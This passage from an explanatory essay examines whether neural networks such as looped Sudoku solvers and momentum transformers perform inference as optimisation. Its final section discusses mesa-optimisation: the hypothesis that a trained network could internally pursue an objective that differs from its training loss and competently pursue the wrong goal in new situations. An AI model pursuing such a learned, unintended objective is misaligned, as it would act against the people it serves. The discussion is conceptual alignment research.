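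Shi and colleagues also give computer-assisted proofs that wrong fixed points can vanish in this way in small models trained on 4 by 4 Sudokus. The input changes gradually in the proofs but abruptly in the search, so the proofs show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it explains a success. For the full-size Sudoku and maze models, the evidence is numerical.

The state from which a new attempt starts also matters. On a set of puzzles TRM had failed, adding random noise to the final states and continuing recovered none of them, at any noise level tested. Adding noise to the original starting state recovered substantially more. On selected failed Sudokus, the chance of recovery dropped sharply if the noise was added even two steps into the run. Shi and colleagues therefore restart the model for every changed input.

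### Finding an answer and recognising it

These methods offer three grounds for trusting an answer: training that draws the network towards right answers, agreement between several runs, and a check against the rules of the task. Shi and colleagues tested each method with and without a program that checks answers, which helps to separate these grounds. In the table, the first figure is the percentage correct when the method selected its own answer, and the figure in brackets is the percentage with the checker.

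| Task | TRM | TRM, run longer | Equilibrium Reasoners | Input-conditioned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.1 (98.2) | 98.8 (98.8) | 99.7 (99.9) |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 85.1 (91.6) | 87.4 (95.0) | 99.1 (100.0) |
| Light-Up | 99.7 | 99.7 (100.0) | 80.2 (91.4) | 100.0 (100.0) |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 80.9 (84.9) | 57.7 (77.1) | 88.4 (95.9) |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 67.7 (75.4) | 17.4 (26.7) | 86.7 (95.9) |
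| Heyawake | 86.4 | 84.3 (87.8) | 18.8 (31.6) | 94.5 (99.1) |

Longer runs lowered TRM's accuracy on Maze-Hard from 91.6% to 85.1%, much like the overthinking reported in 2022. TRM selected the answer from each run by its halting score, which sometimes ranked a wrong route above a right one from the same run. With the checker, accuracy returned to 91.6% but rose no further, because the extra steps had found almost no new solutions.

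The assurance that comes from training may not carry over to other tasks. Equilibrium Reasoners did very well on Sudoku but solved only 17.4% of Tapa puzzles, in which the player shades cells according to numerical clues. Even with the checker, they solved only 26.7%, so most runs never reached a right answer. Shi and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, trained these models themselves, and the original recipe might need different settings for each task. Still, the results show that random starts and noise don't automatically turn right answers into attractors.

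Agreement between runs is informative only if wrong runs tend to disagree. If a tenth of starting states lead to the right grid and the rest all lead to the same wrong one, a vote will choose the wrong grid, and more runs will only make the majority look more convincing. Agreement also stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones if training for path independence succeeds completely, because all runs then agree on every puzzle.

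A checker avoids this problem. In the same example, at least one of 128 independent runs would almost certainly reach the right grid, and the checker would identify it whether or not the model had settled, even if the other 127 runs agreed on a wrong one. But a checker can only pick an answer that some run has found, so the figures in brackets still differ a lot between methods.

### Unique answers and easy checks

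Sudoku suits all three approaches unusually well. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so training can push every starting state towards the same target, and two runs that disagree can't both be right. Checking a grid takes a fraction of a second, and any full grid that obeys the rules and keeps the clues is the solution.

Mazes with several shortest routes lack the first advantage. The original maze test used for HRM and TRM counts only one route per maze as correct, so training on it penalises the others. Huang and colleagues found that training on these mazes was unstable and that extra steps at inference didn't reliably help, so they built a set in which every maze has a single shortest route. On the original mazes, the model from *Reasoning on the Simplex* matched the given route 92.0% of the time, but 99.7% of its answers traced a connected route from start to goal. Most of the answers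 marked wrong were therefore valid routes, although some may have been longer than necessary. Checking a maze is also harder than checking a Sudoku. A program can easily confirm that a route is connected, but to confirm that it is the shortest, it has to find the shortest length, which is nearly the same as solving the maze.

Open-ended writing is harder still, because a question can have many good answers of different lengths, and no short list of rules separates them from the bad ones. Movahedi and colleagues say they tested their model only on algorithmic tasks, not natural language, and Helbling and colleagues leave less structured tasks to future work.

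*Reasoning on the Simplex* includes a small test on language. A model with 201 million parameters repeatedly updates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, its accuracy was 32.0% after one step, 28.4% after eight, 49.5% after 16 and 51.9% after 24. GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters scored 44.2% and 49.2%, using far less computation per question. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 76.1% after 16 steps to 74.4% after 24.

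Repetition clearly improves this model's accuracy, but not gradually. The improvement comes at around the depth where training began to correct the model's predictions, so the model may have learned to be right at that depth rather than to improve with every step. The test also scores the likelihood of given answers rather than having the model write its own. Because it compares accuracy at different numbers of steps, it can't show whether the questions on which the model settles most firmly are the ones it gets right.

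## What follows from calling inference optimisation, and what does not?

If a network's layers are steps of descent, methods that speed up descent should also improve the network. One of the oldest is the heavy-ball method, which adds momentum. Applied from layer to layer, it gives the hidden state z a velocity v:

new v = βv − η∇E(z)
new z = z + new v

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity survives.

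Momentum helps most when an energy is much steeper in some directions than in others, as with E = ½a² + 50b². A plain gradient step has to be small enough not to overshoot along b, so it moves slowly along a. With the best fixed step size, plain gradient descent removes about 2% of the error per step, while heavy-ball momentum with the best settings eventually removes about 18% per step.

### Networks with momentum

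Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization Algorithm Inspired Deep Neural Network Structure Design*, proposed that modelling a network on a faster optimisation algorithm may improve it. They proved that a plain network takes gradient steps on an energy if all its layers share one symmetric, positive definite weight matrix. They then built networks modelled on faster algorithms and let training choose the weights, without requiring them to meet the proof's conditions. They call the connection an analogy. Their networks still did better than standard residual networks on three image benchmarks.

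*Momentum Residual Neural Networks* (Sander, Ablin and colleagues, 2021) added momentum to residual networks to make their updates reversible, so that training can reconstruct earlier states instead of storing them. Momentum barely affected accuracy in image classification. With 101 layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% with or without momentum, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.4% with it and 76.9% without. On ImageNet, the error was 23% with momentum and 22% without. But momentum did help in learned sparse coding, where the layers are modelled on descent of a known energy. We would expect this difference if ordinary image blocks are not descent steps, although a network with 101 layers may also have no need for faster descent.

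Transformers gain more. *YuriiFormer* keeps the attention and MLP layers but feeds their outputs into a velocity. Its best version uses Nesterov's method, which computes each step at the point the velocity is carrying the state towards. On web text, this version lowered the validation loss from 2.990 to 2.920 with 12 layers and from 2.758 to 2.702 with 24 wider layers.

Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, tested which part of an optimiser matters. They combined momentum with two kinds of preconditioning, taken from Adam and Muon, two optimisers that developers use to train weights. Adam rescales each number separately, while Muon evens out the sizes of the update in different directions. These are the validation losses on web text:

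| | No preconditioning | Adam-style | Muon-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
| With momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Momentum helped in every column, but the preconditioned versions with momentum did worse than momentum alone. A more flexible form, triple momentum, reached 2.934.

### Does the gain come from faster descent?

Some of the gain comes from size. *YuriiFormer* reports the same parameter count, 124 million, for its small models, but this leaves out 38.6 million parameters in a table that sets each token's initial velocity. Gai and colleagues controlled for size by widening the ordinary transformer to match the parameter count of the triple-momentum model. On a collection of simple children's stories, the loss was 1.158 for the ordinary model, 1.145 for the widened one and 1.127 with triple momentum. The extra parameters therefore explain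 about 40% of the gain.

The two models in that comparison still differ in memory. The widened model holds 900 numbers per token, while the momentum model holds 768 for the state and 768 for the velocity. A fairer control would add a second set of numbers that doesn't act as a velocity.

A velocity also lets a network compute more functions. A smooth flow on a line can't turn every x into −x, because the paths from 1 and −1 would have to cross. With momentum, two inputs can pass through the same point at different velocities and then separate. Sander and colleagues show that a 15-layer network with momentum can learn −x³, which an ordinary residual network of the same depth failed to learn.

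Momentum may also make the weights easier to train. When Gai and colleagues trained all the weights with a version of Adam instead of mostly with Muon, the advantage of triple momentum shrank from 0.074 to 0.041. They did not retune the learning rates, which may explain part of the drop.

The optimisation view has also led to predictions that failed. Newton's method usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent near a minimum, but in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* an attention layer modelled on it did consistently worse than ordinary attention. Layers modelled on momentum and Nesterov's method trained faster, in models of 30 to 160 million parameters. The Newton layer used a rough approximation, and the energy isn't convex, so its failure doesn't refute the view. But such experiments are a weak test of the analogy if we count successes as evidence for it and blame failures on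 the implementation.

A better test would be whether momentum reduces the number of layers needed. If it speeds up descent, a shallow network with momentum should match a deeper one without it, and the advantage should shrink as depth increases. The gains in *YuriiFormer* do shrink, from 0.070 with 12 layers to 0.056 with 24, but the deeper model is also wider. *YuriiFormer* describes optimisers as "design analogies rather than literal solvers" and doesn't assume that the layers consistently minimise one energy. That seems right, because a design can work well even if the analogy behind it describes the trained network poorly.

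### Jumping to the answer

A network can also produce an optimiser's answer without running an optimiser. In amortised inference, most of the computation for the search happens during training, and the network then maps each new input directly to roughly the answer a search would have found. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) contrasts this with iterative inference, which optimises separately for every input. If the task is to double x, an iterative network can adjust its estimate z in steps to lower ½(z − 2x)², while an amortised one multiplies x by 2.

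The shortcut is exact in this case, but on harder problems it usually leaves an error called the amortisation gap. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), by Marino, Yue and Mandt, illustrates the gap with a handwritten digit that a model represents with two numbers. Gradient ascent on the model's objective finds better values for the two numbers than a network that predicts them directly.

*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) compares the approaches on an optimisation problem where lower scores are better. A network whose ten steps were trained separately and then fine-tuned scored 23.84, and one whose ten steps were trained together scored 24.43. A network that predicted the solution directly did substantially worse. The paper concludes that predicting the solution in one step is the wrong kind of approximation for this problem,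 though a larger direct network might have narrowed the gap.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision, describes a continuum from inference in a single leap to inference in many small steps that each evaluate the current solution. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) describes a hybrid in which a network receives its current estimate and the gradient of the objective, and learns to output a better estimate.

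### Telling them apart

The intermediate states may not reveal which kind of inference a network performs. Suppose two networks have to double 1.5. The iterative one moves z halfway towards 2x in every layer. The amortised one adds x in the first layer, x/2 in the second, x/4 in the third and so on, without ever using z to choose its move. Their states are identical, so a tuned lens would show the same gradual refinement in both. The difference appears if we add 1 to the state after the second layer:

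| After layer | Both, undisturbed | Iterative, disturbed | Amortised, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 3.125 | 3.625 |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 3.0625 | 3.8125 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Disturbing the state can distinguish an iterative network, which corrects the error, from an amortised one, which carries it to the end. In versions of this test, the path-independent models of Anil and colleagues recover from a changed starting state, but the hierarchical reasoning model usually does not recover when researchers add noise to its state. The late layers of Llama respond to a missing layer more like the amortised network.

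The test researchers have used most often is to **run extra steps**. If we keep repeating the fourth layer, the iterative network continues towards 3, while the amortised one adds 0.1875 each time, so it reaches 3 and then goes past it. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues pass this test, but repeating the last block of ResNet-110 raised its test loss.

One test is to change the objective and check whether the network moves towards the new answer. If x changes from 1.5 to 2 after the second layer, the iterative network moves towards the new answer, 4. The amortised one ends at 3.25, because its first two moves used the old x. But if the task changes from doubling to tripling, neither network adjusts, because the factor of 2 is built into the weights of both. The test works only if the objective is part of the input or researchers can find it in the weights and edit it. In-context regression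 comes closest to meeting this condition, because each prompt supplies new examples to fit. Adding a digit to a Sudoku also changes the constraints, but not the rules. It is hard to find a study that changes the rules, for instance by requiring a trained solver to also put all nine digits on both diagonals.

Passing all three tests wouldn't prove that a network takes many small steps. A block that always sets z to 2x, whatever z was before, passes them all because it recovers from any disturbance, leaves z unchanged when repeated, and adjusts when x changes. Its update is exactly a gradient step of size 1 on ½(z − 2x)², so it jumps to the minimum in a single step of gradient descent.

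### Why AI safety researchers care

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Training searches for weights that lower the loss, and the resulting network may search for outputs that score well on its own objective. That objective could agree with the loss on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. In an unfamiliar situation, such a network might competently pursue the wrong objective, whereas a network that had only memorised useful responses would be more likely to make unsystematic mistakes.

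Even if every forward pass were optimisation in this sense, every language model would be a mesa-optimiser only under some definitions of the term. One example to consider is a looped Sudoku solver that repeats one block until its grid stops changing and usually reaches the solution from a random starting state.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a blog post about evolution as an analogy for AI, uses the same definition. The looped solver's movement through possible grids resembles a search, but it isn't clear that any part of the solver represents a score. The hidden states of the hierarchical reasoning model contain information about rule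 violations, but there is no good evidence that the model uses this information. Its halting mechanism scores the current answer, but that score determines when the model stops, not which grid it tries next.

The definition is also unclear about gradient steps. The block that moves z halfway towards 2x computes the difference between them, but never the energy ½(z − 2x)². One could argue that the difference represents the objective well enough to satisfy the definition, or that the objective exists only in the analysis.

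Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour, as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The looped solver qualifies if it reliably reaches the solution, whatever happens inside the block. A marble in a bowl also qualifies, and so does a contractive block that always settles on the wrong answer, because its target set then consists of wrong answers.

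In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan warns against inferring optimisation from good results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, so if a system optimised for whatever its presence increases, the cap would be an optimiser. The looped solver produces far more correct grids than a copy with scrambled weights, but so would a table that lists the answer to each puzzle. In a later review of the post, Filan describes its underlying view as "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

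His follow-up, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, argues that the comparison can also miss real optimisers. Suppose a program searches for the solution, and a second solver would take over if the program were removed. Removing the program would not make the results worse, even though the program is searching when it is present.

The criteria can disagree in several ways:

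| System | Better results than without it? | Reaches the answer despite disturbances? | Internal search with an explicit score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped solver | Yes | Often, if trained for it | Unknown |
| Table of answers, read once | Yes | No | No |
| Table of answers, read at every step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search program with a spare solver, but no protection for its memory | No | No | Yes |

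The second column of the table shows a test that Filan rejects, the third shows Flint's criterion, and the last shows the criterion of Hubinger and colleagues. The search program fails Flint's test because a disturbance could replace its best grid with a wrong one paired with a perfect score.

One response to the bottle cap example is that optimisation comes in degrees, and that a stronger optimiser succeeds in a wider range of circumstances. A bottle cap does nothing if somebody unscrews it. The looped solver works from many starting states and perhaps with some noise, but it cannot respond if somebody switches off the computer or changes the rules.

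### An energy is not a goal about the world

Even if the solver took exact gradient steps on a known energy, it wouldn't have a goal beyond its own state. The energy depends on z and the puzzle, but the updates can lower it only by changing z. Suppose the solver controlled a robot arm that could swap the printed puzzle for an easier one. A system whose goal was to have a solved puzzle on the table might make the swap. The looped solver wouldn't, unless it had also learned to predict what the arm does and to choose movements for their effects.

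Calling a network an optimiser can imply very little. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimisers" for small transformers that perform in-context regression, although the transformers' objective is only the squared error on a few pairs of numbers. If the standard is internal search, these transformers fit the term better than most language models do, but their objective does not refer to the consequences of their outputs.

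Conversely, a system can pursue a goal in the world without any descent between layers. A language model could write down several plans, predict their results in text and choose the best. This search would take place over many forward passes, each of which could be entirely amortised.

Some people think this kind of analysis makes inference by descent look more unusual than it is. In their view, which extends the account of Greff and colleagues, a transformer is already an unrolled iterative estimator of the next token's probabilities, with different weights at each step. Gradient descent on a network's activations would then be a normal part of deep learning and no reason for concern.

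The behaviour of Llama's late layers counts against this view, but even if the view were entirely correct, the form of the updates wouldn't reveal what a model is estimating. Most of a language model's estimates may be harmless, such as which word comes next, but the same kind of layers could also refine an estimate of which plan would best achieve some result. To tell the difference, researchers would have to work out what the hidden state represents and how the model uses it to choose its outputs.
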